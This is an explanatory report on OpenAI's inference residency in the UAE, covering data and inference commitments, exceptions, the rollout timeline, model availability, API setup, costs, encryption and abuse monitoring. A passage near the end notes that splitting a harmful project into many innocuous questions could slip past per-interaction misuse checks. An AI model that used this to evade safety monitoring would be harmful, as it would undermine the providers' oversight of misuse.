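# OpenAI's inference residency in the United Arab Emirates

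## What inference residency is and how it came to the UAE

In August 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that some customers could have its AI models run on chips inside the United Arab Emirates, an option it calls inference residency. It is open to eligible organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for educational institutions) or the API, through which a customer's own software sends requests to OpenAI's models. These customers could already keep their saved data in the country. The UAE was the third region to get inference residency, after the United States and Europe, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

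Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output. If a lawyer pastes a contract into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, the computation that produces the summary is inference. Large models run on GPUs. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes GPUs as specialised chips optimised for parallel computation and particularly suited to training and deploying AI.

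That computation can happen in a different country from the one where the contract is stored, because different machines do the two jobs. Saved conversations sit in storage for as long as the customer keeps them. A GPU uses the text only while it generates the answer, and it can receive the text and send back the result over a network. For example, customers on ChatGPT Business, a plan for smaller teams, can choose a region for their stored content, but according to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, the choice does not "determine where ChatGPT processes requests and generates responses".

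OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes two commitments to Enterprise and Edu customers. Under data residency, OpenAI stores a customer's content at rest, meaning saved on disk, in a region the customer selects. Under inference residency, OpenAI also runs the model on GPUs in that region. Inference residency requires data residency in the same region. An organisation can therefore store its content in the UAE with or without inference residency there, but it cannot run its prompts in the UAE while storing them in Europe.

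Both commitments apply only to customer content, which is what the customer and its users put into the service and get out of it, such as prompts, files and answers. System data (account details, billing, high-level usage statistics and logs without content) is not covered and may go abroad whatever the customer has chosen.

### One prompt, five stages

Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi has both commitments switched on for the UAE, and an employee uploads a contract to ChatGPT and asks a question about it.

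1. The prompt travels to OpenAI over an encrypted connection. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) specifies TLS 1.2 or later, a version of the protocol that also protects ordinary web browsing. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the prompt on the way. It has no bearing on the route the prompt takes, and neither residency commitment fixes that route.

2. OpenAI's servers check who the user is and pass the prompt to the machines that will answer it. Ordinary processors (CPUs) do this, and OpenAI allows for it to happen outside the selected region. The same exception covers some work on the content itself, such as extracting the text from an uploaded PDF or Word file. Neither commitment fixes this stage.

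3. The model runs on the prompt. This is the stage that inference residency fixes: the GPU must be in the UAE. The commitment covers more than the writing of answers. It also applies when a model turns documents into embeddings, the lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning.

4. The answer goes back to the employee. A GPU in the UAE has produced it, but OpenAI does not promise that every step of the delivery stays in the country. OpenAI lists the coordination of steps across its services among the things that may happen elsewhere, and adds that it may hold some data outside the region for a short time and then purge it automatically.

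5. OpenAI saves the prompt, the file and the answer in the conversation history. Data residency fixes this stage. The saved content stays in the UAE, along with its backups and replicas, and OpenAI encrypts it on disk with AES-256, a standard cipher.

Encryption helps least at the GPU stage. A model cannot work on encrypted text, so the contract has to be readable inside the machine that runs the model. A compliance officer who knows where the data is stored still has reason to ask where that machine is and whose law applies to it.

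OpenAI states on its help page that inference residency does not keep all processing in the region. However, Farouk El Hamzawi, OpenAI's head of enterprise for the Middle East and North Africa, said in Fast Company Middle East's *The Gulf’s AI maturity test, according to OpenAI* that the arrangement "creates a closed regional loop for both data storage and processing". His description is accurate for GPU processing and data storage but too strong for sign-in, routing and the handling of uploaded files, so the help page is the safer guide to what a customer can expect.

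The settings apply to the workspace, the organisation's own ChatGPT environment, wherever the user is. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* explain, in an entry about a model that UAE inference residency does not cover, that the restriction is "based on where inference runs, not your location". An employee who opens the company's workspace in London should still get answers from a GPU in the UAE. OpenAI does not promise this to someone in Dubai with a personal ChatGPT account.

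### From Europe to the Emirates

OpenAI began with storage in Europe. On 5 February 2025, it gave new ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces the option of keeping their content at rest there. It promised API customers that it would handle their requests in the region and keep no copy of the prompt or the answer on its servers. European API customers therefore had some commitment about processing, as distinct from storage, from the start.

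In an update on 27 October 2025, OpenAI extended storage at rest to the UAE, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India. It publicised the wider list on 25 November in *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025). The same day, The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, ran a story about OpenAI's customers in the UAE.

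VentureBeat reported that the November expansion covered only data at rest, and that OpenAI's documentation then offered inference residency only in the United States. Computerworld's *OpenAI expands data residency for enterprise customers* went further, saying that inference would still run on American infrastructure. A customer could not tell from the lack of a guarantee where a given prompt would be processed, only that OpenAI had not committed to a location. Either way, a bank or ministry with rules about location could store its conversations in the UAE but had no assurance that the model would process them there.

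On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced in-region GPU inference in the United States or Europe for eligible customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT for Healthcare. Going by VentureBeat's account from November, only the European option was new.

### When UAE inference began

Inference residency in the UAE predates the August announcement, although the announcement reads like a launch and Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reported that OpenAI had "switched on" the service in the country. A 6 June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, which OpenAI had last edited the day before, already lists the UAE as a region where inference residency is "currently available". It also names the only model offered there and two ChatGPT features that do not work, and it applies the same model limit to the API.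 These details suggest that the service was already running rather than just planned, but they do not show that any customer was using it.

The interview with El Hamzawi, which was online by 23 July, also suggests this. In it, Fast Company Middle East described UAE inference residency as "now available". El Hamzawi called it an early milestone and said there would be more to share soon, which is consistent with the company having the service in place but holding back publicity.

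The exact start date is unclear, but OpenAI most likely opened the option between January and 5 June 2026. The January announcement named only the United States and Europe, and the help page included the UAE by 5 June. OpenAI's other pages do not narrow that range. The post in which OpenAI logged its October and January steps still had no entry for UAE inference on 1 September 2026, after the UAE announcement. The OpenAI release notes have no launch entry either, and mention UAE inference residency only in passing, on 26 October 2026. They also omit the storage expansion of October 2025 and the inference launch of January 2026, so the missing UAE entry is weak evidence about the start date.

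The public announcement therefore came in August 2026, at least eight weeks after the service first appeared in OpenAI's documentation. Storage had followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with an update in October 2025 and fuller publicity in November.

Press accounts also misdate the storage launch. OpenAI's record has the UAE joining on 27 October 2025. tbreak dates the launch to "last September", which would be September 2025. Middle East AI News gives November, which matches the later and better-known post. Fast Company Middle East places both storage and inference in 2026, which is a year late for storage.

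### What the announcement was for

OpenAI presented the August step as a response to customers who needed more than local storage. In the statement that tbreak carried, El Hamzawi said the company was "giving eligible customers greater control over where AI workloads are executed", and that this would support institutions that need "stronger regional assurances" as they use more AI. He had made the same argument in July, telling Fast Company Middle East that local storage was a prerequisite but "was not the full answer" for regulated organisations. For a bank, he said, an in-country deployment keeps processing within UAE jurisdiction, fits local expectations about where data should be, and cuts delay in applications that need a quick response.

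These reasons come from the seller, but the one about jurisdiction follows from how the service works. Once the GPU is in the UAE, the model no longer processes the customer's text under another country's law. The claim about speed also depends on routing. OpenAI leaves itself free to send a prompt through a server abroad on its way to a GPU in the UAE, which could lose part of the time saved.

The UAE was the third region to get inference residency, ahead of much larger markets. In late November 2026, OpenAI offered storage in ten regions and inference residency in three. Japan, India, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Korea had storage only. Middle East AI News took the UAE's position as a sign that OpenAI saw enough demand and infrastructure there to justify GPU capacity in the country, but it quoted nobody at OpenAI in support. The claim about infrastructure is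 at least plausible, since OpenAI had promised a 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

The service OpenAI announced in August was narrow. On 31 August, OpenAI still listed only one model for UAE inference, GPT-5.2, which Enterprise customers had first received in December 2025. By 30 October, OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for ChatGPT. By late November, the whole GPT-5.6 family was available there, though several features were still missing.

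## What ChatGPT customers are promised

OpenAI sets out its promise to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers in its help article on residency, which it revises often. Copies from 6 June, 31 August, 30 October and 26 November 2026 all contain the same commitment to run the model on GPUs in the UAE. Over that period, OpenAI changed much of the surrounding detail, including which models are available, which features are missing and what rules apply to administrators.

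### Getting it and checking it

Inference residency depends on data residency, which OpenAI offers to new Enterprise and Edu customers and applies when it sets up their workspace. OpenAI describes no way for an existing workspace to move its storage to the UAE. Inference residency is for "eligible" customers. OpenAI does not define "eligible" in any of the four copies, and it refers anyone who is unsure to its sales team.

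By 26 November OpenAI had also limited inference residency to the United States for organisations that buy ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software. These customers can still store content in any of the ten regions, including the UAE. But because inference residency must be in the same region as storage, a Dubai company that buys through Amazon must choose between storing content in the UAE with no promise about where inference happens and having both storage and inference in the United States.

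Data residency costs nothing extra on either plan. OpenAI gives no price for inference residency in ChatGPT. tbreak says that storage is free and that inference "rides on the same eligibility", but it doesn't explicitly say that inference residency is free. Buyers may want to get the price in writing.

An administrator can check the setting in ChatGPT on the web, under General in the workspace settings. The Workspace Details section there has one line for the data residency region and another for the inference residency region. The data residency line can appear without the inference residency line, so an administrator checking for inference residency needs to find the second one. If the whole section is missing, the workspace has no residency configured. The lines are for information only, and the storage region cannot be changed there.

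A change to the inference setting applies only to new conversations, a rule OpenAI had added to the article by 30 October. If a bank gets UAE inference residency on a Monday and an analyst continues a conversation from the week before, a GPU in another country may process the next question, along with the earlier text the model needs to answer it.

A customer relying on the help article alone has to take OpenAI's word for where inference runs. The settings page shows how OpenAI has configured the workspace, but not which GPU answered a particular prompt. The customer's network records don't show this either, because they end at the first server the request reaches. In the article, OpenAI names no outside auditor, describes no test of where inference runs and states no remedy if a prompt goes to the wrong country. It may cover some of this in contracts or audit reports.

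The wording has also become slightly weaker. In the June, August and October copies, OpenAI called inference residency a "location guarantee" for GPU execution. In the November copy, it dropped that phrase and wrote only that inference residency "keeps" GPU execution in the region. The practical meaning looks the same, and OpenAI still writes in the overview that execution happens "exclusively in-region". But OpenAI can rewrite a help article at any time, so a bank that needs a guarantee should have one in its contract.

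### What has to stay in the UAE

The promise covers customer content in the features that OpenAI lists in the article. The list had seven features in June and twelve in late November, including conversations, files, saved memories, projects, generated images and data analysis results. New features are not covered until OpenAI adds them to the article. Anything on an employee's own laptop or phone is also not covered.

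Analytics and indexing may also happen abroad, along with sign-in, routing and text extraction from files. In June, OpenAI gave only sign-in checks and request handling as examples of ordinary CPU work that could leave the region. By 31 August, it had added text extraction. The June list was open-ended ("including but not limited to"), so OpenAI was probably making an existing exception explicit.

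Document extraction is the most important of the CPU exceptions, because the software has to read the whole document. A confidential report can pass in readable form through a server in another country before a GPU in the UAE processes it. OpenAI sets no deadline for deleting data it temporarily holds abroad.

Suppose a credit officer at a bank in Abu Dhabi uses a workspace with UAE inference residency. The officer uploads a borrower's annual report as a PDF, asks ChatGPT for a summary, then asks it to add recent news about the borrower from the web.

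| Step | Location | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The officer signs in | Need not be in the UAE | OpenAI exempts authentication |
| OpenAI saves the PDF | Must be in the UAE | Data residency covers files, backups and replicas |
| Software extracts the text from the PDF | Need not be in the UAE | This is CPU work |
| The model reads the text and writes the summary | Must be in the UAE | This is GPU work on customer content |
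| The model writes a search query | Must be in the UAE | This is also GPU work on customer content |
| A search provider receives the query and returns results | May be in the UAE, depending on the provider | The provider's own terms apply |
| The model reads the results and extends the summary | Must be in the UAE | This is GPU work again |
| OpenAI saves the conversation | Must be in the UAE | Data residency covers conversations |

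The bank's information can leave the country at two of these steps. During extraction, the entire report may go abroad. During the search, the provider receives the query, which could contain as little as the borrower's name. Even so, the fact that the bank is looking into a company may itself be confidential.

The bank can prevent the second of these by turning web search off. OpenAI mentions no setting that would keep text extraction in the UAE. The officer could try to avoid extraction by pasting the PDF's text into ChatGPT. However, since 4 August ChatGPT has converted pastes of more than 10,000 characters into attachments, according to OpenAI's release notes, and most annual reports are far longer than that. OpenAI does not say whether these attachments go through the same extraction as an uploaded file, but the user can move the text back into the message with a click.

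Elsewhere, a workspace that turns off web search might still have what OpenAI calls internal search, an offline search of OpenAI's own index. UAE inference residency does not support internal search, so turning off web search leaves a UAE workspace with no search at all. An administrator has to decide whether current information from the web is worth sending queries to an outside provider.

The same applies to connected apps, such as a company's Google Drive or Slack, and to MCP servers, which are programs that give a model access to outside tools and data. Once ChatGPT sends information to one of these, the third party's terms determine where it goes. This may come up more often because OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that many organisations have built, and steering customers towards plugins, which can combine instructions with connected apps. Most affected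 Enterprise workspaces will lose their custom GPTs on 11 December 2026. With plugins, the residency promise covers only the content on OpenAI's side.

On ChatGPT Business, OpenAI keeps a copy of every prompt and answer in the United States for a limited time to monitor for abuse, even if the customer has picked another region. OpenAI says this practice does not apply to Enterprise or Edu, which have separate policies. But it does not discuss abuse monitoring in its Enterprise and Edu article, so a regulated customer has reason to ask whether any copies of its content leave the UAE for that purpose.

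### Two public descriptions

In the bank example, data can leave El Hamzawi's "closed regional loop" during web search, sign-in and text extraction. Fast Company Middle East also said the processing takes place on "dedicated GPUs", but OpenAI promises only that the GPUs are in the country, not that any are reserved for a particular customer.

Middle East AI News reported in August that customers could keep model execution, as well as storage, "entirely within national borders". This is literally correct, because OpenAI does keep model execution in the UAE. But a few lines later, the outlet overreached by presenting inference residency as the answer to regulated sectors' need for assurance that "the data processing itself never leaves the country". The same report later lists sign-in, routing, analytics and third-party apps among the limits, which gives readers who get that far a fair picture.

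OpenAI acknowledges in the article that some processing may leave the region, and suggests that customers who need stricter controls ask about its roadmap for "broader compute residency options". In June and August it wrote that this was "being actively developed". Since October it has written that the roadmap "is still being developed", which makes it seem a little further off.

### Models and features from June to November

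The four copies also show which ChatGPT features a UAE workspace gets. In the table, "excluded" means OpenAI lists the feature as unavailable or unsupported with UAE inference residency.

| | 6 June | 31 August | 30 October | 26 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2 only | GPT-5.2 only | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 family |
| Image generation | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | No longer excluded |
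| Internal search | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| ChatGPT Work | Not yet launched | Excluded | Excluded | No longer excluded |
| Improved memory | Not yet launched | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| GPT-Live | Not yet in Enterprise or Edu | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Workspace agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Dots | Not yet launched | Not yet launched | Not mentioned | Excluded |

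The models available in UAE workspaces have improved but still lag behind those available elsewhere. In June, a UAE workspace had only GPT-5.2, while Enterprise customers building agents in ordinary workspaces could already choose GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had reached the UAE by around 21 October, when OpenAI last edited the October copy. But OpenAI had begun bringing GPT-6 to Enterprise chats on 7 October, according to its release notes. By late November, there were newer models. Workspaces that require UAE inference cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. OpenAI gives no reason for the delay, but limited GPU capacity in the country is one plausible explanation.

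An organisation in the UAE can avoid the delay by doing without inference residency. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a model's availability in a country is separate from its support for inference residency there. In an earlier version of that page, from before the UAE option included GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that eligible users in the UAE could still use GPT-5.6 in workspaces without the setting. Two people in the same Dubai office building can therefore have different models if only one of their employers has switched on inference residency. For a customer with no firm rule about where processing happens, the newer model may well be worth more than inference residency.

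ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July, is an agent for longer tasks. It can do research, work across a company's files and connected apps, and produce finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It was on by default in most Enterprise and Edu workspaces from late July, so its absence from the UAE in August was a substantial gap.

By 26 November OpenAI had removed ChatGPT Work and image generation from its list of UAE exclusions. Image generation most likely works there now, since OpenAI also includes its inputs and outputs in the list of content that residency covers. ChatGPT Work is less certain because the list of covered content does not name it, and OpenAI says a new feature qualifies only if the article identifies it as supported. The list's general headings may cover the conversations and files that Work handles, but an administrator should confirm this with OpenAI before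 relying on it.

Two of the features still excluded have older substitutes. Improved memory, introduced on 25 June, lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats when it answers. UAE users still have the earlier version, in which ChatGPT remembers details it has saved. GPT-Live powers OpenAI's newer voice conversations, in which users can interrupt and, since August, upload files. UAE users can still use its predecessor, Advanced Voice, if their workspace has it.

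Workspace agents have no such fallback. Teams build these agents once and share them for jobs such as a weekly report. The agents can run on a schedule or answer questions in Slack. They became generally available on 22 May, but OpenAI did not mention them in the June, August or October copies of the article, so a customer reading it in those months could not have known whether they worked in a UAE workspace. This omission is a reason to treat the list of exclusions as incomplete and to ask about any feature that matters before signing.

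Dots, OpenAI's agents, do not support UAE inference residency, although OpenAI can store a new dot's long-term data in the UAE. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch page, dots run on GPT-6 Astra and each has its own computer in the cloud. A dot can work towards its user's goals around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, says dots are "enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise". It is not entirely clear what this means for a UAE workspace. As a general rule, OpenAI disables features that inference residency does not support, but it covers dots under a separate heading, where it writes only that they "do not support" the UAE option. By contrast, it states outright that GPT-Live and workspace agents are not available. An administrator should check that dots are off, because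 any dot that did run would probably use GPUs in another country.

Some workspaces with data residency had dots before the general launch, and those dots may temporarily be stored outside the right region. OpenAI gives itself 30 days after the launch to move them, and it warns customers not to assume that an existing dot has already moved.

Data residency brings a few smaller restrictions in the UAE and other regions. Users can share a custom GPT only with people in the same data residency region. Since June, administrators of ordinary Edu workspaces have been able to let members export their data, but OpenAI does not offer this in workspaces with a residency region.

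### How the UAE compares with the United States and Europe

OpenAI makes the same basic promise, with the same general exceptions, in all three inference regions. For example, text extraction may happen outside the region for a German bank with European inference residency, just as it may for an Emirati bank.

The regions differ in what customers can use. All four copies have a separate list of limitations for the UAE but none for the United States or Europe. Personal dots support inference residency in both the United States and Europe, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol run in both. The UAE list leaves out some gaps. For example, when OpenAI released ChatGPT for PowerPoint to Enterprise and Edu customers in July, it listed support for European inference residency and did not mention the UAE.

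Storage also differs by region for ChatGPT Sites, a tool that turns a user's work into a website or a small app, such as a project tracker or an internal portal. In June and August, OpenAI did not support Sites in any workspace with data residency. Since October, OpenAI has stored and hosted new Sites for workspaces with American or European residency in their own region. Workspaces with UAE residency can use Sites too, but their regional setting does not apply to a Site's storage or hosting. If an employee in Abu Dhabi turns a customer list into an internal web app, OpenAI makes no commitment to keep the app or its data in the UAE.

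## How UAE inference works in the API

The API has its own residency rules, which leave more of the work to the customer than ChatGPT's do. OpenAI sets up the region for a ChatGPT workspace, but when a bank builds an OpenAI model into its own app, the bank's developers choose the region for each project. They also have to pick a model and a type of request that OpenAI can process in the UAE. OpenAI calls its developer documentation the "source of truth" on API residency. On 23 November 2026, that documentation listed three models for processing in the UAE, none of them from the GPT-6 generation.

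### Setting up a UAE project

A company that wants its requests processed in the UAE goes through five steps, according to OpenAI.

1. It contacts OpenAI's sales team, which decides whether it is eligible for data residency at all.

2. It gets a separate approval for the UAE. No other region has this requirement. OpenAI gives neither the reason for it nor the criteria, and sends customers back to the sales team for help.

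3. It gets approval for one of two settings that limit what OpenAI keeps, Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, and signs a contract change called a Modified Retention amendment. OpenAI asks this of customers in every region except the United States.

4. It creates a new project and selects the UAE as its region. A project is a section of a company's API account with its own settings and access keys.

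5. Its software sends requests to ae.api.openai.com instead of OpenAI's general address.

Since 21 August, customers have had an alternative to the last two steps. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), they can keep a project with no fixed region and choose regional processing for a single request by sending it to a regional address. A bank could then send customers' letters to a regional address and questions about public documents to OpenAI's general address, where newer models are available. OpenAI's sample code covers only the American and European addresses, but the written rule applies to any region, endpoint and model that support regional processing.

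The flexible set-up is easier to get wrong. If a developer leaves the country prefix off the address, nothing restricts where OpenAI processes the request. A bank with strict rules would probably do better to keep its confidential work in a separate UAE project.

### Storage and processing

Selecting the UAE gives a project local storage for the services OpenAI supports there. Local processing also depends on the model and the endpoint, the part of the API that handles a particular kind of request. OpenAI warns that support for storage "does not imply support for regional processing". In regions without local processing, OpenAI may process and temporarily store customer content elsewhere.

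OpenAI blurred this distinction when it announced the ten storage regions in November 2025, before UAE inference existed. It wrote that requests made through regional API projects "are handled in-region", which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean that a model in the UAE would answer a UAE project's requests. OpenAI does not promise this for storage-only regions in its developer documentation.

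Most ordinary text requests go through Chat Completions, an endpoint that takes a conversation and returns the next message. Customers outside the United States cannot ask OpenAI to save these exchanges, and their required retention setting keeps the text out of the abuse monitoring logs. OpenAI therefore stores almost no data from these requests, so local processing was a much bigger change than local storage for a UAE customer that uses only this endpoint.

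The API now has six processing regions, three more than ChatGPT. OpenAI's documentation lists the same three for both, but *Versionshinweise* (2026), the German edition of OpenAI's release notes, announced on 10 November that GPT-6 Luna could also run in India, Japan and Australia.

The documentation still listed those three countries as storage-only on 23 November, so it can be almost two weeks behind. It also still had entries for the Assistants API, which OpenAI shut down in August. OpenAI had listed the same three UAE models on 6 November. That list may also be out of date, so a customer should check with the sales team.

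### Which models run in the UAE

When UAE inference launched in August, GPT-5.2 was the only model available, tbreak reported. It was about eight months old, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 family. By November, the newest model available there was GPT-5.6 Luna, which was four and a half months old.

| Model | API release | Processing in the UAE on 23 November | Regional surcharge |
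|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Yes | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | Yes | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July 2026 | Yes | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | 9 July 2026 | Not listed | 10% where available |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | Not listed | 10% where available |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | No | 10% where available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | No | 10% where available |

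The UAE is not as far behind as it was in August, but its newest model, Luna, is the smallest in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI describes Luna as suited to efficient, high-volume work, and Sol as the one for the hardest tasks. For difficult work, the best choice in the UAE may well be the older GPT-5.5, which OpenAI introduced as a model for "complex professional work". ChatGPT customers in the UAE are slightly better off, since OpenAI listed the whole GPT-5.6 family for them on 26 November.

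American and European customers have the GPT-6 generation. In Europe, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra with residency. It limits the two GPT-6.1 models to the US and Europe, so a UAE project that uses them cannot even store its data in the UAE.

The model available for processing in India, Japan and Australia is newer than any available in the UAE. GPT-6 Luna reached those three countries seven weeks after its release, while GPT-5.5 took more than four months to reach the UAE. However, GPT-6 Luna is the only model OpenAI has announced for processing in the three countries, so developers have more models to choose from in the UAE.

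The Indian option also has tighter conditions. Customers in the UAE can use either Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, but customers in India must have Zero Data Retention approved and active, according to OpenAI's release notes. Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026) reported the same requirement, and also that customers in India cannot use OpenAI's hosted tools with local processing. The outlet is small and used an OpenAI system to help prepare the article.

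It is unclear whether a UAE project's request to a model that cannot run in the country would fail or be processed abroad. Administrators can avoid the problem by limiting the project to the three supported models, using the programmable controls over model allowlists that OpenAI added in May. This would stop a developer from switching to GPT-6 Luna, which is newer and cheaper but not supported in the UAE.

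### Which requests stay in the country

OpenAI's regional summary covers three groups of services. Only one of them, Chat Completions, has processing in the UAE. The other two have storage only:

- **Batches**, which are large sets of requests that a customer submits together and collects later.
- **Audio**, which covers transcription, translation and the conversion of text into speech.

An insurer in Abu Dhabi might want to transcribe its recorded calls, summarise each one, and sort a month of claims in an overnight batch. It could have the summaries written on a GPU in the UAE, but OpenAI doesn't commit to running the transcription or the batch there. To have the claims processed in the UAE, the insurer could send them one at a time through Chat Completions. It would need another way to transcribe the calls inside the country.

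Storage residency makes almost no difference for transcription, because OpenAI keeps no copy of the recording or the transcript once it has answered the request. The customer's exposure comes from the processing, which OpenAI does not commit to doing in the UAE.

It is unclear whether the UAE has local processing for the Responses API, OpenAI's newer endpoint for applications that use tools such as web search. India, Japan and Australia have it. The regional summary does not mention the API for the UAE, but it also leaves it out for the United States, where OpenAI certainly offers it, so the omission is weak evidence either way. A company that plans to build an agent should get a written answer before it starts.

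The newer Decisions API, which turns text and images into short structured answers, has regional processing only in the United States and Europe. GPT-Live, a newer service for spoken conversations, supports data residency only in those regions.

To send images, a UAE customer needs additional approval for an "enhanced" version of its retention setting. For documents, OpenAI supports files that the developer encodes in the request. The separate file storage service keeps files until the customer deletes them, even under Zero Data Retention.

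Developers often ask a model to reply in a fixed format described in a schema, a list of the fields the answer should contain. OpenAI treats the schema as system data, which residency does not cover, so it may be processed or stored outside the UAE even when everything else is set up correctly. If a bank names a field "suspected sanctions breach", that phrase may leave the country, although residency still covers the customer's name and the model's finding. Developers can keep such details out of the schema by using neutral field names.

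### What it costs

OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing with models released on or after 5 March 2026, the day it released GPT-5.4. The surcharge applies to GPT-5.5 but not to GPT-5.2, released twelve weeks before the cutoff.

For a company whose monthly usage would cost $10,000 at ordinary rates, the difference is:

| | GPT-5.2 in the UAE | GPT-5.5 in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Usage at ordinary rates | $10,000 | $10,000 |
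| Surcharge | $0 | $1,000 |
| Monthly bill | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Yearly bill | $120,000 | $132,000 |

This comparison covers only the surcharge. The base cost of the same job could also differ between models, because models can differ in their rates and in how much text they generate. A company that needs local processing for only 30% of its GPT-5.5 usage could use the request-by-request option and pay an extra $300 a month instead of $1,000.

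When UAE inference launched with GPT-5.2 alone, no customer had to pay the surcharge. Both models that OpenAI has added since then carry it.

Using a previous-generation model can add more to the cost than the surcharge. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.) Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that this was at most half the price of Luna's predecessor, and that Luna also did better on benchmarks.

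A service with a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month would cost $200 a month on GPT-6 Luna without residency. On GPT-5.6 Luna, at September's prices, it would cost at least $400, or at least $440 with the UAE surcharge. At those minimums, the surcharge accounts for only $40 of the $240 difference, and the rest comes from GPT-5.6 Luna's higher prices. The ratio would be the same for a service a thousand times larger.

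### Where the encryption ends

A server has to decrypt each request before a model can process it. For the American and European addresses, OpenAI says it uses a service from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, to make sure decryption happens inside the selected region.

OpenAI does not mention the UAE address in that commitment. Requests may still be decrypted in the UAE, through Cloudflare or some other arrangement, but OpenAI has published no assurance that they are. A request could therefore be decrypted on a machine abroad, re-encrypted and sent to a GPU in Abu Dhabi without breaking OpenAI's promise about inference.

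OpenAI makes a broader promise for its newest regions, India, Japan and Australia, where it says both request handling and model computation take place in the chosen country. Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026) carried the same statement for India. OpenAI does not define request handling there, so it may or may not include decryption. For the UAE, OpenAI commits in its documentation only to local inference. A UAE customer could reasonably ask for the Indian wording, with decryption named explicitly.

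A customer can also run a partial test by timing a connection. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so every millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. If a server in Abu Dhabi sends a TLS handshake to the UAE address and gets a reply in two milliseconds, the machine that replied is within 200 km. That would rule out Europe, Bahrain and Doha. A slow reply would prove much less, because cables rarely run straight and busy machines take time to answer. The test also locates only the first machine that decrypts the request, not the GPU or any machine in between.

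### How OpenAI looks for misuse

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts and answers. OpenAI can use them to review an account's past activity, for example if it suspects someone of using a model to write malware.

UAE customers must use either Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention. Both remove most of this record by keeping customer content out of the logs, with narrow exceptions. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, a customer can still use features that save its data, such as stored conversations. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI ignores requests to save an exchange in Chat Completions or Responses, although some other services still keep data until the customer deletes it.

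Even under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI may keep an encrypted, partly processed form of a prompt on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work. GPT-5.5 supports only this longer type of caching. The data stays on that machine, so if OpenAI processes the request in the UAE, the data should stay in the country too.

The customer gains confidentiality, but OpenAI loses some of its ability to detect misuse. OpenAI says that the automated checks it already runs under Zero Data Retention evaluate each interaction individually. Someone who splits a harmful project into twenty harmless-looking questions could therefore pass every check, whereas with ordinary logs OpenAI could compare the questions afterwards. OpenAI makes customers who use either setting responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies, so in the UAE the bank or ministry that runs the application has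 to do more of the policing.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a way to recover some of that ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a system that looks for misuse across several related interactions without showing staff the underlying text. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's rival Anthropic had instead required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention.

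Private Safety Processing still requires the text to be stored somewhere. By November, OpenAI's documentation described one version in which the customer provides the storage, which a UAE bank could presumably keep in Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI also reserves the right to change the rules for individual customers. With written notice in advance, it can withdraw a model from Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring and apply one of two alternatives:

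- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing.** OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. Staff do not review the content unless the law requires it.
- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI can impose this where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may keep content that its automated classifiers flag as a possible violation, and staff may read it.

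Neither description includes the country where OpenAI would keep the content. The general residency promise may not cover the safety log, because it applies to storage only "to the extent the endpoint requires data persistence to function". On a strict reading, that excludes the log, since a model can answer a question without one.

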